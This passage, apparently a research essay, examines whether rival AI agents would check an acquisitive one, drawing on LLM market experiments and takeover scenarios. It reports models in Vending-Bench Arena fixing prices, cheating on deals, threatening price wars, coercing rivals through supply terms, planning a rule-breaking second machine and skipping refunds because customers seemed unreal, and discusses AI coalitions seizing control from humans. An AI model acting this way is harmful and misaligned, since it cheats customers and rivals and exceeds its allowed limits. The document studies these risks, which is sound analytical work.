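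Traders earn different profits at the competitive price. A seller who asks $2.60 loses customers to others who accept $2.00. But at $2.00, a seller whose cost is $0.75 still earns $1.25 in every round, while one whose cost is $1.75 earns $0.25. Low-cost sellers keep their advantage however many rounds the market runs, as do players with lower costs in a contest.

### The same market with language models

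Struski and colleagues replaced the people with language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers used the same model for all 22 traders in a market and instructed each trader to maximise its profit. They ran ten markets per model, each lasting five rounds.

The program picked a trader at random up to 300 times a round and each time let that trader post a price. A bid counted only if it beat the best earlier bid, and a bid that reached the lowest asking price became a trade. The same rules applied to sellers in reverse. Each trader could trade once a round and could see every earlier offer.

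No model fully reached the competitive outcome. In the table, dispersion is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. Efficiency is the share of the possible $7.50 gain that the traders made.

| Traders | Trades, round 1 and round 5 | Average price | Dispersion | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's subjects | 5 and 6 | $1.80 and $2.03 | 11.8% and 3.5% | not reported |
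| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 and 6.2 | $2.33 and $2.13 | 27.6% and 11.7% | 79% and 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 and 4.1 | $1.94 and $2.24 | 24.7% and 28.1% | 83% and 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 and 3.5 | $2.00 and $1.82 | 20.1% and 15.6% | 47% and 67% |

GPT-5.4's fourth round had the lowest efficiency of any round, at 36%. In its first round, the average price happened to be exactly right, at $2.00, but individual prices were typically about 40 cents off, and the traders made less than half of the possible gain.

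Much of the loss came from haggling. Traders usually improved on the best offer by a single cent. If the best bid is $1.00 and the lowest asking price is $3.00, closing the gap a cent at a time takes about 200 of the round's 300 turns and produces one trade. Gemini's traders typically accepted an offer when the gap was about 50 cents. GPT-5.4's traders mostly waited until the gap had almost disappeared, and averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round. Struski and colleagues concede that a longer round might have allowed more trades, but a market that takes longer to settle also wastes more before it settles.

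GPT-5.4's traders also bargained poorly when the other side of the market made the first offer. The first trader to respond almost always opened at its own limit, the price that left it no profit. An agent that learned of this habit could take the whole gain from such a trade. Rivals built on the same model are likely to share its weaknesses, so having many of them may not protect a market from an agent that bargains better.

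The smallest model came closest to the human results. Its price dispersion fell by an average of 19% a round, compared with 26% for Smith's subjects, so it ended further from the competitive price mainly because it started further away. At that rate, it would match the subjects' final dispersion after about six more rounds. The two larger models showed no sustained decline in dispersion.

Wang, Xu and Zhang also found in 2025 that larger models trade less like people, though the experiment wasn't designed to compare large and small models. Jia and Yuan, who used different models and trading rules, had reported in 2024 that language models didn't reach the competitive price at all. The human benchmark comes from only one session and includes no efficiency figure, so the comparison with people rests mainly on prices.

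### Why failure to converge isn't proof of collusion

In 2025, Agrawal and colleagues treated high prices and repeated one-cent price cuts as evidence that language-model traders were colluding. This assumes that traders who aren't colluding would reach the competitive price, which Struski and colleagues' results make doubtful. A price of $2.20 might come from sellers who are colluding or from traders who are bad at closing deals. One-cent cuts are just as ambiguous, because a trader that copies the last offer it saw would also make them.

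GPT-5.4's results can't have come from successful collusion by either side. In round four, buyers and sellers together gained about $2.70, whereas competition would have given each side $3.75. Even if one side had taken the whole gain, it would have earned less than by competing, unless the other side traded at a loss.

GPT-5.4 mini is harder to judge. Its average price of $2.33 in the first round favored sellers, but the average fell in every later round, as it would if rivals were slowly undercutting one another.

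A colluding seller gives up sales now to keep prices high later. To detect collusion, researchers need to know how a seller responds when a rival cuts its price, or why it keeps its own price unchanged.

### Algorithms that keep prices high

Calvano and colleagues found this kind of restraint in 2020 between pricing programs that learned by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each possible price and gradually favors the best. After long training, they charged more than the competitive price. If one program cut its price, the other responded with cuts of its own, which faded over several periods. Nobody had programmed them to do this. But the training was slow and costly, and a competitor could easily exploit the result, so companies had good reasons not to use such programs.

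Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, instead used OpenAI's GPT-4, which needed no training on the market. Two copies of the model each set prices for one firm over 300 periods. Each copy received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The two couldn't communicate, and neither was told that its rival was a computer. The prompt set the goal of maximizing long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or retaliation.

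The experiment's demand formula implies the following profits for a product that costs $1 to make.

| Prices | First firm's profit per period | Second firm's profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47, the competitive price | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge $1.92, the monopoly price | $34 | $34 |
| First firm cuts to $1.66, second stays at $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

The first firm gains about $7 for one period by cutting its price. If the second firm retaliates and both charge $1.47 for even one period, the first firm loses about $11 compared with the monopoly price. A firm that expects retaliation therefore has good reason not to undercut.

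Prices and profits in the experiment settled above the competitive level, and how far above depended on the wording of the prompt. Fish and colleagues ran two versions 21 times each. One repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. It led to higher prices, and profits close to a monopolist's. The other encouraged riskier experiments and pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. It led to lower prices, but they were still above the competitive level. The reminder about undercutting added no new information, because agents with the first prompt also answered correctly that undercutting sells more when the researchers asked them.

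An owner could therefore make an agent compete harder by adding a sentence to its prompt, but one who didn't consider this could just as easily end up with near-monopoly prices.

Poor judgment explains some of the result. A few runs with the first prompt ended with prices above the monopoly level, which even a cartel wouldn't want. But Fish and colleagues had chosen GPT-4 because it set prices better than the other models they tried when it had no rival. They also tested whether concern about retaliation kept prices up. About 3,000 times, they went back to an early period of a completed run, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and continued from there. The agents set substantially higher prices than they had with their original notes. However, only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the original notes mentioned price wars, so this concern is unlikely to be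 the whole explanation.

The finding has held up in later tests. Fish and colleagues reported high prices with the more recent GPT-5.2, with unequal demand, and when the two firms used different pricing algorithms. They found similar results in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models selling several goods divided the markets among themselves.

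More capable competitors don't necessarily compete harder. Han, Huffman and Liu found that human managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while less skilled managers undercut their rivals more and earned less. In a 2026 study of real markets, Adams and colleagues found that companies that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster. This fits the laboratory results, although companies whose markups were already rising may have been more likely to adopt AI.

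In Fish and colleagues' market, two firms that both charged the monopoly price would earn 51% more than under competition. But the main experiment had only two firms, and keeping prices high usually becomes harder as more competitors join. In Chiu and colleagues' simulated job market, language models that could see the previous winning prices kept undercutting one another.

### Vending machines side by side

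Andon Labs tests AI models by having them run businesses. In its basic test, described in *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, stock the machine, set prices and deal with complaints. In the Arena version, several competing models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score.

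The prompt for the basic test tells the model to maximise its profit and says that only its final bank balance counts. The results therefore show how models compete when told to make as much money as possible, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a model would gather more money than its task needs.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in the Arena. They knew that they were writing to other AI systems, but not which ones. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Sol proposed that they all charge at least $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus 5 matched the lower price the next day. Sol then demanded that the simulation's management fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

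Sol had a strong incentive to cheat. If three machines share the customers equally at $2.15, each earns about 22 cents per customer. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so a machine that charges a cent less can nearly triple its profit, to up to 64 cents per customer, until the others respond.

Breaking the agreement barely lowered the price. Once Opus 5 had matched Sol's price, the margin on a bottle was 64 cents, down from 65. At a cent a day, prices would take about two months to fall to the wholesale cost. The number of broken agreements is therefore a poor measure of how much excess return rivals have eroded. Over the six July games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

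A model that broke an agreement faced no penalty except whatever the other models did in response. Models could send complaints to the management address, but nobody acted on them. Nobody enforced competition law either, although Opus 5 noted in one run that fixing prices might violate it, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

### Earnings alone and against rivals

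Opus 5 earned an average of $11,182 when it ran a machine alone, according to Andon Labs' leaderboard. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and TechRepublic both wrongly present this figure as its average balance against rivals in the July competition.

GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619 alone, less than Opus 5, but won the Arena competition. TechRepublic reports that it refunded customers $655 over the six games, compared with $8.54 for Opus 5. The margins of error on the two solo averages overlap, so Opus 5 may not have had a real lead for competition to overturn.

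Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a later round that allows a better comparison. Three newer models each ran alone six times and also competed against one another in four games.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance against the other two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
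| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three models earned less with rivals nearby than they did alone. GPT-6 Sol's earnings fell by the largest amount, but it still won three of the four games. When each model ran alone, GPT-6 Sol finished with 1.56 times as much money as Opus 5.5 and 1.37 times as much as Grok 4.7. When they competed, those ratios fell to 1.30 and 1.33, so competition removed nearly half of its lead over Opus 5.5 but only a small part of its lead over Grok 4.7. With only four games, luck could account for much of these differences.

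The locations may also have differed. Together, the three machines in the Arena ended with nearly twice as much money as GPT-6 Sol's machine did alone, so they can't simply have been dividing one solo machine's customers. Some of the change in each model's balance may reflect a busier location rather than the rivals' behavior.

Neither version tests compounding for long. A model can reinvest its early profits in inventory, but once the vending machine is full, more money doesn't increase sales. GPT-6 Sol turned $500 into $10,530 against rivals, a 21-fold gain, but an agent that started with $500,000 couldn't multiply its money that much with one machine.

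Andon Labs doesn't deduct the cost of running a model from the model's balance. A simulated year cost $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, the highest scorer when working alone. Astra finished with $15,515, about $1,090 more than GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting the fees reduces its lead to about $380.

The solo scores also provide a measure of copying lag based on money earned. Andon Labs estimates that the best Chinese models trail the best Western ones by about 111 days, which is close to the four-month lag of open-weight models on general tests of ability. However, Andon Labs fitted straight lines to a few record-setting models and left out any that lost money.

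### Which models form cartels

Models differ widely in how readily they collude, and newer ones don't consistently do it more or less. Andon Labs found price cartels involving Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 joined them less often, though it once agreed to a deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they didn't keep to agreed prices. Andon Labs thought that when Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it was usually because of the risk of punishment rather than for ethical reasons.

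Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4. If both models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten.

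The difference between the next two Opus models is harder to explain by chance. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times in its four games and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs. But the two models faced different rivals, and a model is more likely to join a cartel if another model invites it.

Colluding didn't obviously increase profits. GPT-5.5 accepted none of Fable 5's offers and still finished ahead of it in the Arena. An outsider can do well when others fix prices, because it can charge slightly less and take their customers. Where buyers always choose the cheapest machine, one competitor that refuses to join may be enough to ruin a cartel. But GPT-5.5 may also have been better at running the business. Fable 5 also finished behind Opus 4.8, which sometimes colluded.

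These models often recognized that they were in a simulation, and some used that to justify their behavior. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers weren't real. It also called price-fixing unethical and illegal, then considered presenting it as "market stabilization". According to Inc. Russia, the researchers regard Vending-Bench as a source of individual observations rather than a firm basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. A model that colludes in a simulation might behave better in a real market, but nobody has shown that current models reliably distinguish between the two.

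### Gaining control over a rival

Some models tried to limit what their rivals could do. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier so that it could dictate that competitor's prices. In the July games, Opus 5 went further by selling stock to competitors at a discount on the condition that they charged retail prices that suited it, and threatening a price war if they refused. It also planned to install a second vending machine, although the rules allowed each model only one.

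The second machine is the closest example in these games of an agent reaching beyond its assigned task, but the profit-maximising prompt gave Opus 5 an obvious reason to want it. The wholesale scheme is a bigger problem for the argument that rivals would contain an acquisitive agent, because a competitor that depends on the agent for cheap stock has less reason to undercut it if doing so means losing the discount.

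Neither model won with these tactics. Fable 5 finished last of the three in its Arena round, and Opus 5 lost to GPT-5.6 Sol. The strategy works poorly in the vending machine business because a competitor that rejects the terms can search the internet for another wholesaler.

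## Would rival AI agents stop an acquisitive one

Competitors in the vending-machine games could switch to another wholesaler, but switching would not have protected them from an agent that controlled every supplier or could overpower anyone who refused to deal with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead this large a decisive strategic advantage, meaning advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2023) sets a stricter test, which requires the agent to have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make.

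### Whether one project could pull away

Bostrom's argument is mostly about timing. Once an AI system does most of the work of improving itself, he expects each improvement to speed up the next, so the system would probably take days, months or a few years to reach far-superhuman ability. Rival projects might trail by as much as countries did in building nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, even though it had spies inside the American program.

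If the climb takes six months and the next project is a year behind, the leader finishes before anyone else has started. If it takes three years and the next project is four months behind, the two climb almost together. Four months is roughly how far open-weight models trail the leading ones.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources could find one big innovation in AI software and quickly outgrow everyone else. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of this scenario. Hanson thinks intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, so no single discovery improves all of them. Other teams are also improving their software and selling one another the results. A project that keeps its discoveries to itself has to out-innovate all of them together, and it gives up the income from selling.

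In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Hanson says that three things are each rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for long. If, for illustration, each had an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. But a reader replied that the first two are related, because a system that could improve itself would also advance in a jump. If those two always occurred together, the chance of all three would be one in a hundred. Since a single link can make the scenario ten times as likely, there is good reason not to treat it as negligible just because it needs several unusual things.

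Takahashi gives another reason why a slightly better agent might not win. To outmaneuver its rivals, an agent has to predict what they will do, and for many predictions the computing needed grows much faster than the size of the problem. Suppose each further step of a negotiation multiplies the possibilities by ten. An agent with ten times its rival's computing power can then look only one step further ahead, and one with a thousand times as much can look three steps further.

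However, Takahashi also argues that an agent could get a large temporary lead by luck and use it to make the lead permanent before the others catch up. Average erosion rates are a poor guide to this danger, because a single agent with one unusually good run would be enough.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about power-seeking AI, stresses the opposition such an agent would face. Even if it could easily break into today's computers, it would face the defenses of its own time, which people would have built with AI's help. It could also be better than any individual human without being better than a large organization that has its own AI systems. Carlsmith thinks people might well catch and correct such agents, even after some serious failures, but he doesn't think this is guaranteed.

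### A small lead in a gradual takeoff

Many people who reject Bostrom's fast takeoff expect something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage in that case. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. At that speed, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months, and technology companies already get that far ahead of one another.

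Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival acquires 100 new ideas a year, the rival is one year behind. If general progress speeds up tenfold and the rival acquires 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 secrets put it only five weeks behind. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secrets.

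Faster progress shortens both the lead an agent needs and the lead it has. A project that begins with a tenth of the necessary lead still has about a tenth of it after the speed-up, unless it produces an unusually large share of the progress. Kokotajlo guesses that one company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough.

The correction doesn't help rivals much if every project keeps all its ideas secret. Each project's progress then depends on its own stock of ideas, so the leader adds to its stock faster than the others. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The cars stay three seconds apart, but the distance between them grows.

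### When growth speeds up with size

Tom Davidson applied similar reasoning to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. The idea is easiest to see in a growth equation:

dx/dt = ax^(1+b)

Here x is the size of an economy, a sets the general pace of growth, and b determines how the growth rate changes with size. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, ax^b. If b is zero, every economy grows at the same rate, so a larger economy keeps the same proportional lead. If b is above zero, larger economies grow faster. If b is below zero, they grow more slowly and smaller ones catch up.

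Suppose two economies have identical technology, so a and b are the same for both. The smaller one has size 1 and initially grows at 3% a year. The larger one is 1.30 times as big, which is the lead an owner ended up with from a 10-point edge that rivals eroded at 38% a year. The table shows the ratio of their sizes over time.

| Years | b = −0.5 | b = 0 | b = 0.2 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
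| 10 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.49 |
| 20 | 1.23 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 1.21 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 13 |

In the last column, the larger economy never has a better method than the smaller one. It starts 7.7 years ahead and keeps that lead, which makes it 13 times as large as the smaller one by year 25. Rivals who have copied everything can therefore still fall further behind in size, so the finding that erosion leaves the leader 30% richer is no longer reassuring.

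Davidson's graphs use b = 1, the column with the most dramatic results. At that value, the equation also makes the larger economy infinitely large before year 26, which is impossible, so it can describe growth only up to some limit. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* acknowledges that accelerating growth fits much of long-run history but has a strange implication when projected forward.

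The historical evidence for a positive b is mixed. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) reports that growth in world output has sped up over the last 10,000 years, but output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas and so raised output again. That loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy can turn output directly into more AI workers.

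Most economists don't expect a large acceleration, as the Forethought essay acknowledges. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted. A small positive b would also leave plenty of time to respond. At b = 0.2, the larger economy in the example takes about a century to become twice the size of the smaller one.

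### Why this fits a bloc better than a single agent

Trade is the first big obstacle to outgrowing everyone. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading and b were 1, the countries producing the other 75% could trade with each other and grow three times as fast as the United States. A country that stops trading has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the American share could reach about 70% if the country gained as much from AI as Britain did from the Industrial Revolution.

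This condition is much harder for a single AI agent to meet. An agent that rents computing power, buys data and sells services is part of a larger economy, and x in the equation is the size of that economy. Its rivals are part of the same economy and grow at the same rate. If an agent with 1% of world output operated alone at b = 1, it would grow at a hundredth of the whole economy's previous rate. The equation therefore gives little reason to fear that a slightly richer agent will automatically outgrow the others. It gives more reason to worry about a large group of agents, or a country, that could supply most of its own needs.

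The second obstacle is copying, which Forethought treats as the most serious objection. The leader has to make its own discoveries, but followers can learn from whatever it announces or sells. American companies would compete to sell their technology abroad, and much of the physical production would happen in countries that already have the factories and workers. To prevent this, a government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson thinks a country could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort of this kind.

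A reply to the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that secrets will become much easier to keep. If AI systems take over the research, no human employees know the important secrets, so spies have nobody to recruit. Rivals could still study the leader's products.

An appendix to the Forethought essay is about whether one company could outgrow the world, a case closer to that of a single agent. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before a rival matches its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's machines could double their own number every month, it would have $512 trillion by then. But Davidson estimates that doubling would take about a year. At that rate, the company would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything.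 He has since become somewhat less skeptical, because a company might reach much better AI before it starts building.

### Copies make good imitators and poor guards

Many AI agents run on the same few models, so a thousand competing agents may not be a thousand independent rivals. This helps with one of the two things we might want rivals to do and hinders the other.

If rival AI agents are copies of the same model, they should imitate each other faster, since copies with the same data and instructions will probably find the same methods. An advantage from a better method should therefore erode quickly among them, unless it came from private information.

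Copies of the same model may all make the same choice about whether to oppose an acquisitive agent. Suppose any one of ten rivals could stop the agent, and each has a 50% chance of trying. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them tries is about one in a thousand. If they belong to three model families and every member of a family decides alike, the chance is one in eight. If all ten are copies of one model and decide alike, the chance is one in two, and adding another thousand copies wouldn't change it.

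Two copies of a model may want different things if, for example, one works for a bank and the other for its competitor, with different instructions and records of what they have done. But if training gave the model a tendency to gather resources, each copy would have it, and the agents policing acquisitive behavior would be prone to it themselves. Kokotajlo's review mentions a scenario he had come to find more plausible than a lone winner, in which many powerful AI systems decide at about the same time to join together and take control from humans.

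Takahashi points out that coordination among distant copies is limited because signals take time to travel and a network can't guarantee that all its members always have the same information and can always respond. These limits matter for trades that take millionths of a second, but very little for a group of agents that has a week to agree on a plan.

Cooperating agents might also distrust one another. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal wealth, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join the first bloc. This distrust would be weaker among agents with a common aim or a reliable way to commit, and copies of one model might have both.

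Agents may fail to compete even without planning to collude, as some did in the pricing experiments. But an owner who sees a competitor earning unusually high profits has a commercial reason to have an agent compete for those profits, and this incentive is probably a better safeguard than the agents' own dispositions.

### Methods, chips and permissions

If an agent's edge is a method, such as a prompt, a trading strategy or a way of organizing work, other agents can learn it or work it out. If the edge is computing power, private data or access to a restricted model, they have to buy the same thing, find a substitute or get permission.

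Suppose an agent has a 10-point edge. Six points come from a method that rivals copy after four months, and four come from exclusive access to data for five years. The method adds 0.02 to the logarithm of the agent's advantage ratio and the data adds 0.20, which gives a ratio of about 1.25. The method accounts for less than a tenth of the gain.

Rivals can still bid for computing power. If chips are scarce, bidding raises their price until an agent earns little more from an extra chip than it costs, and the extra profit goes to the chipmaker. That would limit the agent, provided its rivals can raise money on similar terms. Davidson describes how a leading company might avoid such a contest. Its better demonstrations could persuade investors to lend it enough to buy most of the world's AI chips. The company would be paying partly for the chips and partly to keep them from its rivals, much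 as an incumbent might buy a patent to keep an entrant out.

Exclusive access is the least secure of these advantages in one respect, because someone else can end it. A company that supplies a model can cut off a customer, and a government can order a data owner to share, even if competitors haven't caught up. An acquisitive agent would therefore want to own its inputs or influence whoever grants access to them.

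### Leaving the market

Undercutting works only against an agent that earns its money by selling things. Cheaper competitors don't pose the same threat to an agent that steals, deceives investors or persuades a government to give it a monopoly.

Such gains can also be large and sudden. An agent that doubles its wealth through one fraud adds 0.69 to its log advantage at once, while a 10-point edge that erodes at 38% a year adds at most 0.26 in total. A single successful crime could therefore matter more than years of honest profit, even if rivals keep every market return low.

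Rivals have less reason to stop fraud or market rigging than to compete on price. An agent that undercuts a competitor makes money from the customers it wins, but an agent that exposes a fraud pays for an investigation that benefits everyone else. Suppose an agent is about to rig a market in a way that will cost each of ten rivals $5 million, and any one of them could prevent it by spending $8 million. Prevention would save the group $50 million, but a rival acting alone would spend $8 million to save itself $5 million. The rivals need to share the cost, or someone has to pay them to act. Courts, regulators and insurers exist partly to solve this problem among people.

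Those institutions may be slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI would speed up technology much more than it speeds up human decisions and official procedures. One of its examples is the American drug regulator, which must give at least 15 days' public notice of advisory meetings. If everything else happened ten times faster, a 15-day wait would be like a five-month wait today. An agent whose advantage compounds quickly would gain from each delay. Defenders can use AI to investigate faster, but they can't easily use it to shorten a notice period or a trial.

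Rivals would find it even harder to stop an agent from gaining political influence, because it can do so legally and in public. Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying and activism that AI has made more effective, rather than through war, perhaps after the company has itself come under the control of its AI systems. In the Forethought essay, the leading company similarly lobbies for favorable rules, resists antitrust cases in court and makes the government dependent on its services.

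However, Carlsmith observes that attempts to gain power are often visible and that serious incidents change what people are willing to do. Accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in several countries, and governments have restricted human cloning despite possible demand for it. Early, clumsy attempts by weak agents could prompt similar restrictions. But he also warns that more capable agents will be better at predicting and avoiding attempts that would fail, so a decline in failed attempts could mean that agents have become safer or only that they are more careful.

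### One agent's share and everyone's share

The agents' combined wealth can grow relative to everyone else's even if rivals copy every method, no agent escapes the market and none ever gets far ahead of the others.

Say that 1,000 equal agents together hold 10% of the world's wealth. Their holdings grow at 8% a year and everyone else's at 3%. The ratio between the two groups starts at 1 to 9 and rises each year by a factor of 1.08/1.03, so they are level after

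ln 9 / ln(1.08/1.03) = 46 years

and the agents hold more than half from then on. Each agent's own share has gone from 0.01% to 0.05%. Anyone watching for a single dominant agent would see nothing unusual in the whole 46 years.

| Agents' growth (others 3%) | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 227 years | 476 years |
| 8% a year | 46 years | 97 years |
| 13% a year | 24 years | 50 years |

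One objection is that competition would push the agents' growth below 8%. As they undercut one another, their margins would fall and customers would benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business had kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. They captured about 7% at first, and Nordhaus judged that those profits then eroded at around 20% a year. If AI agents kept the same fraction, they would pass on nearly all the value of their discoveries.

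How much this helps depends on why the agents grow faster. The reply succeeds if their 5-point advantage is an excess return that erodes at 20% a year and no part of it lasts. The advantage then adds a total of 0.25 to the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups, so the agents' share rises from 10% to about 12.5% and stays there.

But rivals can't erode an advantage that comes from spending less than people do. Suppose everyone earns a normal return of 8%, the agents reinvest all of it, and people spend 5% of their wealth each year. The agents still pass half of all wealth after 46 years. If competition pushed the normal return down to 5% and people kept spending 5% of their wealth, the agents would reach half about a year sooner. If people instead cut their spending in proportion to their income, it would take about 73 years.

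Cheaper goods don't change this unless people save some of the money this frees up. A family that pays half as much for everything lives better, but it doesn't own any more of the economy. Wages would help while people still have them, since workers can save from their pay as well as from their investment returns.

Some customers may themselves be AI agents. If an agent that runs a factory buys design work from an agent that runs an engineering firm, a price cut moves money from one agent to the other. Nordhaus measured an economy in which human households were the final customers and also owned the companies. The more agents trade among themselves, the less useful his estimate is for predicting how much of the value people would receive.

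Competition among agents could also raise the price of things that people own. Davidson gives the example of German factories that need AI systems to tell them what to build. If several AI companies compete for the work, the factory owners might keep most of the gains. This would give people an income for as long as they keep the factories. The essay leaves open whether AI companies might eventually buy them.

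Human owners can also stop the process directly. If they withdraw 5% a year from their agents and spend it, the agents' holdings grow no faster than anyone else's. A 5% yearly tax would have the same effect. So the example depends on people allowing agents to accumulate wealth. They might allow it because the wealth legally belongs to the owners, who would get richer on paper every year as their agents reinvest.

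### Influence without a takeover

People might not control what they legally own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. This can happen without any agent planning it, because a company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't. Competition therefore pushes each company to rely on AI, even if all of them would rather keep people in charge.

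On this view, rivalry between agents prevents any one of them from dominating, but it is also part of the problem because it puts whoever holds back at a disadvantage. Holding 50% of wealth is not a special threshold either, because people could lose effective control much earlier if they could no longer understand or reverse what their agents did. Takahashi describes a future in which no agent has a decisive strategic advantage, but nobody can switch off the many interdependent agents, just as nobody can now switch off the internet or the power grid.

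Carlsmith illustrates the same distinction with chimpanzees. No single person or institution rules the world, and people compete constantly, but chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them. If a majority of the most capable AI systems were seeking power against human wishes and driving most economic growth, he thinks humanity's position would be precarious however evenly the systems divided power.

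The case against *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people would notice and respond. They still write the laws, can tax capital and vote for redistribution, and can use AI to understand what other AI systems are doing. An owner who gets good advice from a loyal agent has more control over a complicated business than an owner without one. The outcome then depends on whether the agents are loyal, though rivalry between agents was supposed to make their loyalty matter less.

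### Whether competition selects for acquisitive agents

Even if few agents are acquisitive at first and none changes its behavior, those few may come to hold most of the agents' wealth, because an agent that gathers more than its task needs has more to reinvest. Suppose acquisitive agents start with 1% of all agents' wealth, and their wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster than the other agents' wealth. With continuous compounding, they hold half of the total after 92 years, or after 23 years if the difference is 20 points.

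Owners and developers also select among agents by shutting some down. If each year they find and shut down acquisitive agents holding 10% of that group's wealth, and return the money, the group's share falls even with a 5-point growth advantage. With a 20-point advantage, the share keeps rising unless they find agents holding more than about 18% of the group's wealth each year. The outcome then depends on how well people can recognize such agents and whether they want to, since an owner may see nothing wrong with an agent that is quietly accumulating money on the owner's behalf.

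Selection also requires agents to differ. If nearly all agents are copies of one model, few of them will be much more acquisitive than the others, and customers will choose between models rather than between agents. A customer who compares models by the profit they earn could favor an acquisitive model without knowing it. Takahashi expects autonomous agents to seek computing power and information in any case, and thinks much depends on whether designers can limit this tendency.

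AI agents that are content to finish their tasks and stop have little reason of their own to pursue another agent's profits. The agents keenest to compete those profits away are the ones that want more for themselves. A market full of such agents would effectively limit what each one holds, but would do little to limit their combined holdings.
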